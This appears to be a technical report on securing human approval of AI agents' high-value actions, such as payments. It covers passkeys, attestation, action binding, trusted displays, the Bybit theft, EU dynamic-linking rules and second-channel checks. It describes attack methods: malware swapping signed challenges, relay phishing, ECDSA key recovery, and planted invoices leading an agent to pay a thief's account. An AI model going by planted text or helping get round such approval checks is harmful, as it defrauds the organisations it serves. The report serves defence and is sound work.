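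The content of a prompt also affects how often people approve harmful requests. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions, half of them about harmful requests. Volunteers who saw a conventional short prompt approved 55.0% of the harmful requests. Those who saw the user's original instruction and a full log of the agent's steps approved 32.5%. Adding a statement of the relevant steps' combined effect lowered this to 24.2%, although the study was too small to establish that this last improvement was real. The median decision time rose from 16 seconds with the short prompt to 33 with the fullest version. A director can spend half a minute on each prompt when there are four a day, but hardly when there are several hundred.

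This evidence supports asking for fresh proof rarely and explaining the action's whole effect each time. The right frequency for payments is still a guess, because none of these experiments involved finance staff or required anyone to log in again. A login takes more effort than a click, but the director can still log in without reading the request. Frequent login requests may even train the director to enter credentials on any page that requests them, including one that a thief controls.

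### What a fresh login proves

Even if the director is paying attention, logging in again proves only that they were present recently. The new token in the exchange above records who logged in, when and how, but not the amount or the supplier's account number. RFC 9470 doesn't cover requests whose token fails the service's authorization requirements. A 2025 draft submitted to the IETF, the body that publishes internet standards, proposes a separate challenge for those requests.

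Suppose the director logs in at 14:01 to approve the $2,500 payment. Malware on the laptop waits for the new token and uses it at 14:03 to approve the $500,000 payment. The login is two minutes old and used a security key, so it satisfies both the service's conditions. A shorter window would help little, because the malware can act within a second. To stop the attack, the service would need proof that the director approved this amount for this account.

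## Hardware-backed keys: what a signature from a security key proves

Malware could reuse the director's fresh login because the resulting token contained no details of the payment. A security key, a small device that often plugs into a USB port, can instead produce a new signature for every approval. It signs with a hardware-backed key, a private key created and used inside a chip designed never to release it. Infostealers can't copy this key from the director's laptop as they copy session tokens. What each signature proves depends on the data the device signs and what it checks before signing.

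### A WebAuthn approval, step by step

Websites communicate with security keys and other passkeys through WebAuthn, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026) describes one procedure for registering a key and another for using it. Suppose the company's payment service is at pay.example.com.

The director registers the device once. The payment service sends the browser a random number, called a challenge, and the browser passes the request and the domain, pay.example.com, to the device. After the director touches the device, it creates a key pair to use only for that domain. The service stores the public key with the director's account, and the private key never leaves the device in readable form.

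When the agent later asks to pay $500,000, the approval runs like this:

1. The payment service sends a new challenge, typically 32 random bytes, to the director's browser.
2. The browser writes a short record of the challenge and of the page that asked for the signature.
3. The browser sends the device a SHA-256 digest of this record, together with the domain.
4. The device looks for a key registered for exactly that domain.
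5. The director touches the device, which establishes user presence. If the service requires user verification, the director also enters a PIN or presents a fingerprint, and the device checks it.
6. The device signs the digest together with some data of its own.
7. The service checks the challenge, the page's address, the domain and the signature.

The browser's record, called `clientDataJSON`, looks like this (the values are invented):

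```
{ "type": "webauthn.get",
  "challenge": "q7ZtR1...",
  "origin": "https://pay.example.com",
  "crossOrigin": false }
```

The device's own data, called `authenticatorData`, normally takes up 37 bytes. A digest of the domain fills 32 of them, a set of yes-or-no flags fills one, and a counter fills the last four. The device then computes:

```
signature = Sign(private key,
                 authenticatorData || SHA-256(clientDataJSON))
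```

The symbol `||` means that the second item directly follows the first, so the device normally signs 69 bytes.

The signed data includes one flag for the touch and another for user verification, which is the PIN or fingerprint check. The service never receives the PIN, only the signed flag. By default, WebAuthn treats user verification as "preferred", so an approval can succeed without it. A thief with the director's security key would then only have to touch it. An approval gate should therefore set user verification to "required" and check that its flag is set.

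The counter helps detect a copied key. It rises with every signature, so if the service receives number 41 after number 45, two devices may be using the same key. The counter doesn't show which device has the copy. Some devices leave the counter at zero, which disables this check.

A valid signature shows that the registered key signed this challenge, for a page the browser identified as pay.example.com, after the recorded touch and PIN check. The 69 signed bytes don't include the amount or the supplier's account number, so these affect the signature only if the service derives the challenge from them.

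### Why a signature from a false site fails

Suppose a thief runs a relay page at pay-example.com, with a hyphen where the real address has a dot. The relay can fetch a genuine challenge from the payment service and show the director a perfect copy of the approval page, but the thief still needs a signature that the real service will accept.

If the relay page requests a signature for pay.example.com, the browser blocks the request because the page's own address doesn't belong to that domain. If the page requests one for pay-example.com, the device finds no key registered for that domain and returns an error. Even if the thief had earlier persuaded the director to register the device at the false site, the signature would come from a different key and cover the wrong domain and page address. The thief can't correct the address afterwards without invalidating the signature.

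The protection relies on a trustworthy browser and a service that makes all the checks, and the service's own choices can weaken it. A key registered for the parent domain example.com works on pages at any of its subdomains, so a thief who takes over a forgotten marketing page on one of them could ask for signatures. To reject those signatures, the service would have to notice the unfamiliar page address. WebAuthn also lets a site publish a list of other domains that may use its keys, which is convenient for a company with many national sites but gives a thief more sites to attack. And if the payment service accepts a weaker login when a key isn't available, a thief can use the relay to tell the director to log in that way.

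### What a thief must obtain

The US standards institute NIST defines three assurance levels for login methods in SP 800-63B-4, the current version of its guideline (Choong, Regenscheid and colleagues, 2025). Level 1 accepts a single factor, such as a password. Level 2 requires the user to prove possession and control of two different factors, and the service must offer a phishing-resistant option. Level 3 makes phishing resistance compulsory and requires a key that can't be exported from its device.

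| Method | What a thief must obtain | Can a relay page get it? | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password | The password | Yes | 1 |
| Password and one-time code | The password and a current code, or the secret that generates the codes | Yes | 2 |
| Password and push approval | The password and the director's response on the phone | Yes | 2, with a transferred code |
| Synchronized passkey | An unlocked device that has it, or the cloud account and whatever decrypts its keys | No | 2 |
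| Device-bound passkey | The device and its PIN, or the director's fingerprint | No | 3 |
| Smart card | The card and its PIN | No, if the card signs the connection to the site | 3 |

The table leaves out malware on the director's own computer, which can misuse every one of these methods.

With push approval, the login server sends a notification to the director's phone. In older systems the director only had to tap "approve", or compare a number on the phone with one on the computer and then tap. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* no longer accepts the comparison method, because people approved requests without comparing anything, sometimes just to stop a stream of notifications. The user must now transfer a code between the two devices, for example by typing a number from the login page into the phone. Choosing the number from a short list isn't enough, since a user could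 guess. The code must work only once, and the login must finish within ten minutes. NIST still classes the method as not phishing-resistant, because a relay can copy the number from the real login page onto the false one.

Many governments issue their staff smart cards, which are plastic cards with a chip that holds a private key. A card can resist a relay by signing data specific to the encrypted connection between the computer and the site. The relay has a different connection to the real site, so the signature is useless there.

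A service can meet assurance level 2 even if the director logs in with a password and a one-time code, because it only has to offer a phishing-resistant option. The levels also rate how well a login proves someone's identity, not whether that person approved a particular action. An operator who wants phishing resistance for large payments has to configure the gate to require it for each one.

### Synchronized or device-bound passkeys

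A passkey can stay on one device permanently, or a cloud service can copy it to the user's other devices. A copied passkey isn't hardware-backed in the strict sense, because its private key leaves the chip where it was created, although in encrypted form.

The main argument for synchronizing is recovery. If the director loses a phone, the passkey reappears on the replacement after the director signs in to the cloud account. With a single device-bound passkey, the director is locked out until someone registers a new one. Synchronized passkeys resist relay phishing just as well as device-bound ones, since the browser checks the domain in the same way. NIST accepted them in *Incorporating Syncable Authenticators Into NIST SP 800-63B* (Galluzzo, Temoshok and colleagues, 2024), a supplement to the guideline's previous version. According to the login-software vendor Corbado, earlier versions discouraged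 any copying of keys, and the 2025 version fully incorporates the supplement's change.

But the passkey is now only as safe as the cloud account. As Authsignal, another vendor, summarizes the supplement's protections, the synchronizing service stores private keys only in encrypted form, and access controls keep out everyone but the authenticated user. But a thief who takes over the account may count as the authenticated user. Large providers usually also ask for the passcode of one of the user's devices before they release the keys, so the account password alone often isn't enough. An employer has little control over any of this if the director uses a personal account. Some providers also let users share passkeys, so a valid signature may come from a colleague or a spouse.

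The payment service can tell the two kinds apart by two backup flags in `authenticatorData`. The first records whether the passkey can be copied, and it never changes after registration. The second records whether a backup currently exists. A gate that requires device-bound keys can refuse any passkey with the first flag set.

In W3C's examples, consumers use synchronized passkeys and employees use device-bound ones. Device-bound passkeys are the better choice for a $500,000 payment, because a company has few approvers and can buy each of them two security keys, one as a backup. Synchronized passkeys are sensible for small payments and for the many people who would otherwise use passwords.

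### Attestation: the maker's statement about the device

The device itself reports the backup flags, so a program imitating a security key could set them to any value. Attestation addresses this with a signed statement about the kind of device that created a new passkey, usually signed with a key that the maker installed in the device.

During registration, the device uses its attestation key to sign the new public key and a digest of the browser's record, and adds a certificate that links the attestation key to the maker. The payment service checks the signature and the certificate, then reads a 128-bit number that identifies the device's model. It can look the model up in a database run by the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, to find out how it protects keys. W3C warns that without attestation, the service can't be sure the model number is genuine. Some devices provide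 no attestation, and others sign the attestation statement with the new passkey itself, which gives no evidence of where the passkey came from.

Suppose malware on the director's laptop tries to register a software passkey that the thief controls. If the gate accepts only certain models of security key, it rejects the software passkey. The thief could then buy a genuine key of the right model. To stop that, a company can use enterprise attestation, which reveals each key's serial number, and accept only keys that it issued. Yubico's latest YubiKey firmware raises the number of sites that can receive this serial number from two to 16, according to Biometric Update's *YubiKey 5.8 brings hardware-backed authorization to passkeys*.

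Attestation identifies a device at registration. It can't establish who holds the device a year later, or that the maker's design has no flaws. If someone finds a flaw, the company can search its attestation records for the affected models.

### Malware and theft

Malware on the director's laptop can misuse a security key without copying it, just as it can misuse the device key behind a token. Suppose the director clicks to approve the genuine $2,500 payment. The malware sends the security key the challenge for the $500,000 payment instead, and writes the correct page address into the record. The director touches the key, and the payment service receives a valid signature for the larger payment. If the malware then displays an error, the director will probably touch the key again and approve the smaller payment too. Most security keys have no screen that could reveal the substitution.

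Site binding doesn't help here, because the malware sends the request to the key in place of the browser. Santhanalakshmi Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, points out that most desktop operating systems can't prove which program requested a signature. A device that requires one touch per signature still limits the damage, because the malware has to wait for the director each time. With a stolen session token, it could keep approving payments without the director.

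The PIN gives less protection against malware. The CTAP standard, which governs communication between computers and separate security keys, allows the computer to collect the PIN for the key (FIDO Alliance, 2026). Malware on the computer can then record the PIN as the director types it. A security key with its own fingerprint reader reduces this risk.

A thief can also watch the director enter the PIN and then steal the key. Guessing the PIN is much harder because the key blocks it after a few wrong attempts. The director will probably notice the missing key within a day and can have it revoked, whereas the owner of a copied password may never learn of the theft. But the thief can approve a waiting payment in seconds, so revocation may come too late.

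### Flaws in the chip or its software

In September 2024 the French security company NinjaLab published EUCLEAK, an attack that recovers the private key from Infineon chips, including those in YubiKey 5 devices with firmware older than version 5.7. These chips are designed to keep that key secret.

These devices make signatures with an algorithm called ECDSA, which uses a new secret random number *k* every time. For a digest *h* and private key *d*, the signature consists of two numbers, *r* and *s*. The device computes *r* from *k*, and then:

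```
s = (h + r·d) / k   (mod n)
```

Here *n* is a fixed public number, and division means multiplication by the inverse modulo *n*. Anyone who learns *k* can rearrange the equation:

```
d = (s·k − h) / r   (mod n)
```

Anyone who has the signature and the signed data knows everything on the right except *k*, so they can compute the private key from a single leaked *k*.

In Infineon's software, how long one step of the calculation took depended on secret values. NinjaLab measured the chip's electromagnetic emissions during signing and derived the key from them. The thief needed physical possession of the device, equipment costing about $11,000, and considerable skill. The device also had to produce signatures during the measurement, so a PIN requirement was a further obstacle. Yubico had replaced Infineon's software with its own in firmware 5.7, but owners can't update the firmware of an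 existing YubiKey, so an operator worried about the attack had to replace the devices.

EUCLEAK threatened individual owners whose devices a thief could borrow. The 2026 thefts from Coldcard wallets, which involved no AI system, were far larger and needed no access to the devices. Coldcard is a small device that keeps the keys to its owner's bitcoin offline. *Bitcoin owners rocked by $116 million hack* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that a software update in 2021 changed how the device generated recovery phrases, the lists of random words from which a wallet can recreate its keys. The new method followed predictable patterns, so attackers ran the same process on their own computers, produced many possible phrases and checked which ones opened real wallets.

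On July 30, 2026, thieves emptied 1,196 bitcoin addresses in 41 minutes and took about $70.2 million. By August 3, four waves of theft had taken about 1,816 bitcoin, worth nearly $116 million, from more than 5,200 addresses. Coinkite, which makes the Coldcard, urged everyone who had generated a wallet on one of the devices to move their money. Corrected software alone wouldn't have protected those wallets, because their existing keys remained guessable.

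Keeping a private key inside a chip doesn't protect it if a thief can calculate it without reading it from the chip. If a security key had this weakness, attestation wouldn't reveal it, because the maker's statement identifies the model but doesn't test its random numbers. The weakness would also affect every approver who used that model, so a company that depends on several approvers has a reason to buy security keys from more than one maker.

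### Using keys to sign actions

An operator can already tie an ordinary WebAuthn signature to a payment. Yubico's *Using WebAuthn for Signing* explains that the service can replace the random challenge with a digest of a file, so the signature covers the file's contents. For a payment, the service would compute the digest from the payment details and a fresh random number, because otherwise two identical payments would have the same challenge. However, Delitz (2026) notes in *Passkey Signing* that the device still signs WebAuthn's own data structure, which ordinary software for checking signed documents can't read.

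A proposed WebAuthn extension would remove that limitation. Emil Lundberg of Yubico submitted it to W3C's working group in May 2024. The device creates a second key pair, separate from the login key, and uses it to sign exactly the bytes that the service supplies. Anyone with the public key can check the signature with standard tools. Yubico's *Signing Extension Preview* lists signing PDF documents and software releases as possible uses.

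The simpler signature also lacks a page address, a counter, and any flag recording a touch or PIN check. In *Add "sign" extension*, Lundberg (2024) mentions "possibly unattended" security keys among the intended uses, so a valid signature need not involve a person. According to Delitz, each signing key has a fixed rule on touch and verification, which the device reports through attestation when it creates the key. A payment service that relied on these signatures would have to check this rule at registration. It would also have to put its own name and a single-use number into the signed bytes, since the extension doesn't add them.

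Yubico released YubiKey firmware 5.8 on July 21, 2026, with an early version of this extension. It requires one touch per signature. Yubico's example is an automated workflow that can't change a live database until someone touches the key. The touch shows that someone was there, but malware could have chosen the bytes being signed. A Tech Times article reposted by the FIDO Alliance therefore overstates the evidence when it describes such a touch as proof that a human "consciously authorized that specific action".

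The article also links this ability to CTAP 2.3, which the FIDO Alliance published in February 2026. Yubico's *CTAP 2.3* (2026) describes that version of the protocol as an incremental update that adds a Bluetooth channel and clarifies the rules for smart-card connections. The ability to sign actions comes from the separate extension, which is still a draft.

| Technology | Status of the specification | Availability in 2026 |
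|---|---|---|
| WebAuthn Level 3 | W3C standard since August | Core functions work in ordinary browsers |
| CTAP 2.3 | FIDO Alliance standard since February | Ships in YubiKey 5.8 |
| Action digest as WebAuthn challenge | Possible under existing standards | Individual systems |
| Signing extension | Draft, version 4 | Preview in YubiKey 5.8, no stable browser as of September |

Yubico tells developers not to use the extension in production, and its *5.8 Firmware Specifics* warns that the extension will probably change. The YubiKeys validated under the US government's FIPS 140-3 standard still run firmware 5.7.4, so an organization that must use validated devices can't try the extension on them. On his blog self issued, Michael Jones, who helped edit CTAP, lists the extension as work for after WebAuthn Level 3. For now, an operator who wants signed approvals has to put the digest in the challenge.

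### The Agent Authenticator design

Santhanalakshmi Ganesan's *Agent Authenticator*, from November 2026, takes that route and also gives the agent its own hardware-backed keys. An agent can't use passkeys as people do, because each use needs a human gesture, so a separate program, the authenticator, holds the agent's keys in secure hardware and signs for it. The software that runs the agent reads each service's address from the live connection, as a browser does, so planted text can't make the model supply a false one.

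The human approver first signs a mandate, a statement of what the agent may do. For the invoice agent, it might permit payments to regular suppliers for a month and require a fresh approval for anything above $10,000. The director signs it with an ordinary passkey, using the mandate's digest as the WebAuthn challenge. The design recommends a device-bound passkey.

When the agent tries to pay the $500,000, the authenticator checks the mandate and finds that the payment needs approval. It prepares a record containing the payment, the service's address and challenge, a counter and the mandate's digest. It then sends a summary to the director's phone. The director's passkey signs the digest of the whole record, and the authenticator signs the record with the agent's key. The payment service checks both signatures and the mandate, and confirms that the counter has increased. A smaller payment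 within the mandate needs only the agent's signature.

Santhanalakshmi Ganesan's paper compares the design with five real incidents. One is the Shai-Hulud worm of 2025 and 2026, which stole developers' publishing tokens and used them to insert itself into software packages. Under the design, each release would need a human approval and the agent's keys wouldn't work on another computer, so Ganesan expects the design to block the worm. That judgment is plausible but untested. Ganesan has not built a full implementation, and the security analysis is informal.

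The design also depends on software to decide which programs may ask for signatures, and an attacker with administrator rights on the agent's computer can defeat that check. The attacker still can't produce the director's passkey signature if the passkey is on a separate phone. But the authenticator on the compromised computer supplies the summary the director reads, so the attacker may be able to change that summary while leaving the real payment in the record.

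## Tying the signature to the exact action and showing the signer what it is

On February 21, 2025, Ben Zhou, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, and two other executives approved what looked like a routine transfer between two of the company's accounts. According to Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack*, the chief financial officer phoned Zhou half an hour later to say all the ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, was gone. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* puts the loss at $1.46 billion. The FBI blamed North Korea. The theft involved no AI agent, but it matters for approval gates because the right people approved the transaction with their own keys, and their signatures were valid.

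### What Bybit's signers saw and what they signed

Bybit kept the ether in a wallet made by a company called Safe. The wallet was a program on the blockchain that held the money and would release it once three of its owners had signed. The signers used hardware wallets, small devices like the Coldcard that show some details of each request on their own screens.

The thieves took over a Safe developer's computer and used it to add code to Safe's website. Weiss (2025), in *How North Korea cracked Bybit’s crypto safe to steal $1.5 billion*, reports that the code targeted only Bybit and that the thieves erased it two minutes after the theft. The security firm Sygnia, whose report DL News quoted, found no compromise of Bybit's own systems. Bybit (2025) said that a second firm, Verichains, had reached the same conclusion.

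In a post reproduced in Insurance Journal's *Bybit Hit by Crypto’s Worst Hack With Almost $1.5 Billion Stolen* (2025), Zhou wrote that all the signers saw the correct destination address on a page at Safe's real web address. A passkey's check of the web address wouldn't have helped, because the page did come from Safe. But just before a signer's device received the request, the added code replaced the transfer with a different message. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, worked out the difference from the altered code and the blockchain's records:

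| Field | Transfer on the website | Message the signers approved |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | Another Bybit wallet | A program written by the thieves |
| Amount | The ether Bybit meant to move | 0 |
| Operation | 0, an ordinary call | 1, a "delegatecall" |

A delegatecall lets an outside program run with control over the wallet's stored data. That data included the address of the code that contained the wallet's rules. The thieves' program replaced this address with the address of their own code, so the wallet ran their code instead, and they emptied it.

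After each signature, the added code restored the original transfer before sending it to Safe's server, so the next signer also saw an ordinary transfer. The server accepted the submissions even though the signatures didn't match the transfer. Safe has since added a check for such mismatches. The check would have stopped this version of the attack, but Rivas and colleagues point out that the thieves could also have changed what the web page displayed.

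Accounts differ on why the hardware wallets didn't reveal the switch. Safeheron, which sells a competing product, blames the Ledger device for showing technical parameters instead of the complete transaction. Andrew Fierman of the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis told Communications of the ACM that the signers approved without checking the full details on the device. Both explanations may be right. Rivas and colleagues recreated the two requests with a different hardware wallet and a browser wallet, and found them easy to confuse because much of the content was unreadable code. The most important clue was the 1 in place of a 0, which even a careful signer might have accepted because Bybit had made a legitimate transaction of that type on January 14.

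Blind signing means approving data that the signer can't read. Three blind signatures gave little more protection than one, because all three executives relied on the same website to see what they were signing. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* recommends that signers calculate the transaction's digest on a separate, secure computer and compare it with the one shown on the hardware wallet. This would have exposed the switch, but it requires each signer to compare 64 meaningless characters for every transaction.

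Bybit's wallet carried out exactly the message its owners had signed, but they had seen a different one. The malware in the earlier examples exploited the opposite weakness. The finance director saw the right payment and logged in to approve it, but nothing tied the approval to that payment. An approval gate therefore needs action binding, which makes an approval valid only for one exact action with all its details. It also needs a trusted display, a screen whose description of the action can't be changed by whoever requests the approval.

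### Action binding for the $500,000 payment

*Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) proposes a detailed procedure for binding approvals to agents' actions. The gate begins by writing the action in one standard form. Otherwise, two programs could list the same payment's fields in different orders, and the hash function would produce different digests. Schrock uses the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, which sorts the fields and removes optional spaces. It doesn't change the text inside quotation marks, so the gate must also decide whether to write "500000" or "500000.00".

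For the $500,000 payment, the standard form might look like this (the values are invented, and the real text has no line breaks):

```
{"account":"4471009833","action":"pay","amount":"500000.00",
"currency":"USD","invoice":"INV-2207",
"supplier":"Harlow Components"}
```

The rest of the procedure, slightly simplified, runs as follows:

1. The gate stores this text and computes its SHA-256 digest.
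2. It creates an approval record with the digest, a nonce (a random number for one use only), an expiry time, the name of the payment service and a digest of the company's approval rules.
3. It computes the digest of the whole record and sends it to the director's passkey as the WebAuthn challenge.
4. The director reads the payment details, enters a PIN or presents a fingerprint, and the passkey signs.
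5. The payment service recomputes both digests from the stored payment and the record, then checks the signature against them.
6. It marks the approval as used and pays the account in the stored text.

If an attacker changes the last digit of the account number from 3 to 4 after the director has signed, the payment service computes a new digest that doesn't match the one in the approval record. If the attacker also puts the new digest into the record, the record no longer matches the challenge that the passkey signed. Finding a different payment with the same digest by trial would take around 2^256 attempts. The attacker therefore needs a new signature from the director for the altered payment.

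Other parts of the record prevent other kinds of misuse:

| What happens after the director signs | Why the service refuses |
|---|---|
| Someone changes the amount or account number | The payment's digest no longer matches |
| Someone submits the same approval twice | The service has marked it as used |
| The approval arrives an hour late | It has expired |
| Someone sends it to another payment service | It names a different service |
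| The company tightens its approval rules | The digest of the rules has changed |

The nonce matters when a genuine payment repeats. If the company owes the supplier $500,000 every month, the payment details may be identical each time. Without the nonce, a thief who kept January's approval could submit it again in February. In Schrock's example, an approval expires after 15 minutes.

To enforce single use, the service must check an approval and mark it as used in one indivisible operation. Otherwise, if two copies arrive at the same moment, it might check both before marking either as used, and pay twice. Two payment servers with the same name must also share one record of used approvals, or each could pay on the same approval. Schrock notes that the approval itself can't show whether someone has already used it elsewhere.

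Schrock considers the check strongest when the system that carries out the action performs it, and weaker when a program between the agent and that system does. An agent with another login to the bank could bypass that program. The service also needs a safe response when something is missing. If it can't obtain the company's current rules, for example, Schrock's procedure returns "indeterminate", which the service must not treat as approval.

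Action binding protects only what the action contains. Suppose the text above read "pay supplier 1187" and the payment service looked up the account number afterwards. Someone who could edit the supplier database could redirect the money without invalidating the director's signature, so the action itself has to include the account number. An approval to run a script should likewise include a digest of the script's contents, because someone could replace the file under the same name. An approval to delete "all invoices older than a year" should identify the invoices, since the description may cover more of them by the time the deletion runs.

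### A display built from the action

Binding wouldn't have prevented the Bybit theft, because the signers needed to see the message they were signing. Schrock requires the approver's signing app to build its description from the exact action behind the digest, never from a separate description. For the payment, the app would read the account number from the stored text. The agent can give a reason of up to 280 characters, which the app displays next to the payment details. Schrock treats this reason as an unverified claim.

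Kodathala and colleagues' gateway also separates the two, putting the agent's explanation in a box marked as untrusted. They add a rule that two different actions must never look the same on screen. An app that saves space by showing only the last four digits of an account number breaks this rule, because a thief can look for an account with the same ending.

Hiding sensitive details creates a similar difficulty. Schrock allows the action to contain a digest of the account number instead of the number, so that auditors can check the approval without learning where the money went. But the director can't recognize an account from its digest, so the signing app would also need the real number and would have to check that it matches the digest before displaying it.

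The screen also has to be trustworthy, since malware on the director's device can show one payment and have the passkey sign another. A hardware wallet with its own screen avoids this problem. Ledger (2026) describes the screen on its devices as tamper-proof, which is a manufacturer's claim about its own product, though nobody has reported that the thieves altered what Bybit's hardware wallets displayed.

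Bybit's signers also needed a description they could understand. *Clear Signing* (Bruikman, 2026) describes a standard for this purpose, which a group of wallet makers and security firms launched with the Ethereum Foundation in May 2026. Developers write instructions for turning a program's technical data into plain words, and a public registry distributes them to wallets. A wallet could then show "send 500 ether to this address" instead of a string of code.

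These descriptions accompany the transaction but are not part of it, so they can work with existing programs. This separation also means that a false description would make even a secure screen show false information. Independent reviewers therefore check the descriptions for accuracy, and each wallet decides which reviewers to trust. In the Bybit case, the thieves had written their own program, so a wallet would probably have had no reliable description of it. The wallet's safest response would have been to warn the signer clearly or refuse to sign.

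A readable transaction can still have an unexpected result, because a program's behavior may depend on data that changes between signing and execution. The Ethereum Foundation (2026) said in October that it was exploring a way for the blockchain to enforce a transaction's final outcome. A gate for AI agents could use the same idea, for example by canceling a database change that would affect more records than the director had approved.

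Rivas and colleagues suggest a simpler remedy. Bybit used a general-purpose wallet that could run any program, although it mostly needed to send money. With a wallet that could only make transfers, there would have been fewer kinds of action to describe to signers, and no delegatecall for the thieves to use. An operator can restrict an AI agent in the same way by giving it a tool that pays invoices instead of one that runs arbitrary commands.

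In October 2026, Kodathala and colleagues found that binding a signature to the exact action stopped attackers from using an approval for a different action. They also found that showing approvers the action on a trusted display made them much more likely to refuse harmful requests. However, the approvers in the study were simulated people and language models.

### The EU rule for payments

European banks must tie a customer's approval to a specific payment under a rule called dynamic linking, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018). When an electronic payment requires strong authentication, the bank must tell the customer the amount and the payee. The customer's approval produces a code that is valid only for that amount and payee, and the bank may accept it only once. The bank must also protect the information on the customer's screen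 against tampering throughout the process.

The rule covers both requirements that the Bybit theft illustrates, so it is a good model for approval gates. If the finance director approved a €500,000 payment to a supplier and malware then changed the recipient, the bank would have to reject the code.

The code must cover the amount and payee, but it need not cover the invoice number or the reason for paying, so a director could approve a second payment of an invoice the company has already settled. The rule is looser for batches, where the code has to match only the total and the list of payees. Suppose the director approves a batch with €300,000 for one supplier and €200,000 for another. Someone could change these to €1,000 and €499,000, and the code would still match. A gate should therefore tie the signature to the amount of each payment in the batch.

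The regulation also doesn't specify how to identify the payee. The European Banking Authority (EBA) considered whether a code could cover only the digits of an account number, because some authentication devices have no letter keys. The EBA's *Definition of payee for dynamic linking* allows the bank to use a meaningful part of the number in the code, or none of it, as long as a change of payee still invalidates the code. An operator designing a new gate has no reason to allow this flexibility and can bind the full account number.

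Some payments can go through without this protection. A bank may skip strong authentication for payees on a list the customer has already approved, whatever the amount. It may also skip it for dedicated corporate payment systems if regulators are satisfied that these are at least as secure. A company's $500,000 payment could well go through such a system, so an operator shouldn't assume its bank will ask for a linked code.

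A new EU Payment Services Regulation would make banks check that the payee's name matches the account number before every credit transfer, according to the law firm Freshfields. The check would help if a thief put their own account number next to a real supplier's name. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, adopted its position on the regulation by 27 votes to 0 on October 29, 2026 (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). A committee of the European Parliament approved the text on December 1, and the full Parliament is due to vote on December 14 (The Portugal Brief, *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back*, 2026).

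Amount and payee are of little use for actions other than payments, such as deleting a database, which involves neither. Even the message that emptied Bybit's wallet had an amount of zero, and the harm came from the operation field and the program it ran. A gate for AI agents needs a list of the details that matter for each kind of action, and should refuse any action that has no list.

### Current designs for agents

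Several designs apply these ideas to software that acts for a person. They differ mainly in whether the person signs anything and whether they see the final action.

Rich authorization requests, defined in the OAuth standard RFC 9396, let an application ask for permission to do something specific. Instead of asking for access to "payments", the application can include the $500,000, the supplier's name and the account number in its request. The login server shows these details to the director and, if the director agrees, ties them to the access token. This fills the gap in the step-up exchange, where the new token showed a recent login but not what it was for. The payment service still has to compare each payment with the details and make sure nobody uses the token for the same payment twice. The director also signs nothing, so, as Schrock points out, an outside auditor gets no signature from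 a named person over the action.

In the version of Google's Agent Payments Protocol published in September 2025, users consent to purchases by AI agents by signing statements called mandates. If the user is present, the merchant signs the contents and price of the shopping cart, the user's device displays them, and the user signs too. If the user is away, the user signs limits in advance, such as the kind of product and a maximum price, and the agent buys something within them. The signature then covers only the limits, and the user doesn't see the final purchase before paying. An advance mandate is convenient for buying concert tickets that go on sale at midnight, but it would be a poor way to approve a $500,000 payment to a new supplier.

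Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, developed with Google and announced in March 2026, creates a signed record that links a consumer's identity and instructions to the resulting purchase. The merchant, the bank and the card network can each see only the parts they need. Such a record is mainly useful for settling disputes about what a consumer authorized. It can't show that the app described the purchase honestly when it asked for consent.

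Schrock's authorization receipts cover any kind of action. The approver's key signs the record for one exact action, and the system later adds evidence that it has used the approval. The record can also include a digest of the description that the signing app displayed. An investigator could then check whether that description matched the action, although the digest doesn't prove that the physical screen showed the words correctly.

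| Design | What the approval covers | Who displays the action | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich authorization requests | Details tied to a token, with no signature by the user | The login server | OAuth standard since 2023 |
| Agent Payments Protocol | A cart or advance limits, signed by the user | The user's device | Open specification, first published in 2025 |
| Verifiable Intent | A signed record of the user's instructions and the purchase | The app that collects consent | Specification announced in 2026 |
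| Authorization receipts | One exact action, signed by the approver | The approver's signing app | Individual IETF draft |

The draft on authorization receipts fits the invoice agent best, because it requires the signature to cover the whole action and the display to be built from that action. It is also the least established. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and Schrock's company develops the protocol that the draft describes. The August 2026 revision expires on February 10, 2027, unless a newer one replaces it.

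### What a truthful display cannot do

Even a perfect display works only if the approver reads it. Schrock states that a receipt doesn't prove the approver understood the action. Approvers can develop approval fatigue even when displays are accurate, so a director may stop comparing account numbers long before a false one appears.

A director can also be deceived after reading every word. In bank-impersonation fraud, a caller who claims to work for the victim's bank persuades the victim to approve a transfer, often by saying that the money is in danger. The screen may show the correct amount and the thief's real account number, but the victim approves anyway because the caller has given a reason for both. The proposed EU regulation would require banks to refund many of these victims within 15 business days, according to The Portugal Brief.

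False invoices work in a similar way. If a thief sends the invoice agent a convincing bill with a new account number, the agent requests a payment to that account and the trusted display shows the request accurately. The director may compare the screen with the invoice and find that every digit matches. To discover the fraud, the director needs the supplier's real account number from a source the thief doesn't control.

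## Confirming through a second channel

The finance director can check the account number on a suspicious invoice by phoning the supplier on a number the company recorded before the invoice arrived. This is called out-of-band verification: confirming a request through a different channel from the one it arrived on. The payment service can similarly send its approval request to the director's phone instead of the laptop where the agent runs. Either check is useful only if a thief who controls the first channel doesn't also control the second.

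### What makes a channel separate

Channels can share a device, an account, a network or an administrator, and a thief can use anything they share to compromise both. Many companies give staff one login for email and chat. A phone app runs on a different device from the laptop, but that helps little if one IT administrator can reset the director's login and register a new phone. If an office phone system runs over the company's network, an intruder who breaks into the computers on that network may be able to break into the phones too.

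NIST is less strict about devices and accepts a second channel that ends on the same device as the first, provided the device doesn't leak information between them without the user's participation. Malware can cause such a leak, so a separate device is safer for a $500,000 payment.

An operator can test a proposed second channel by listing everything an attacker would have after taking over the first, then checking whether any of it gives access to the second. The table applies this test to two attacks. In one, malware controls the director's laptop, including its open sessions and saved passwords. In the other, the attacker has the account of an IT administrator who can reset logins and edit the staff directory.

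| Second channel | Can malware on the laptop reach it? | Can the administrator's account reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chat reply | Yes, if chat is open there | Yes |
| Email | Yes, if the mailbox is open there | Yes |
| Text message | Only if the phone copies its messages to the laptop | Only if the administrator manages the phone contract |
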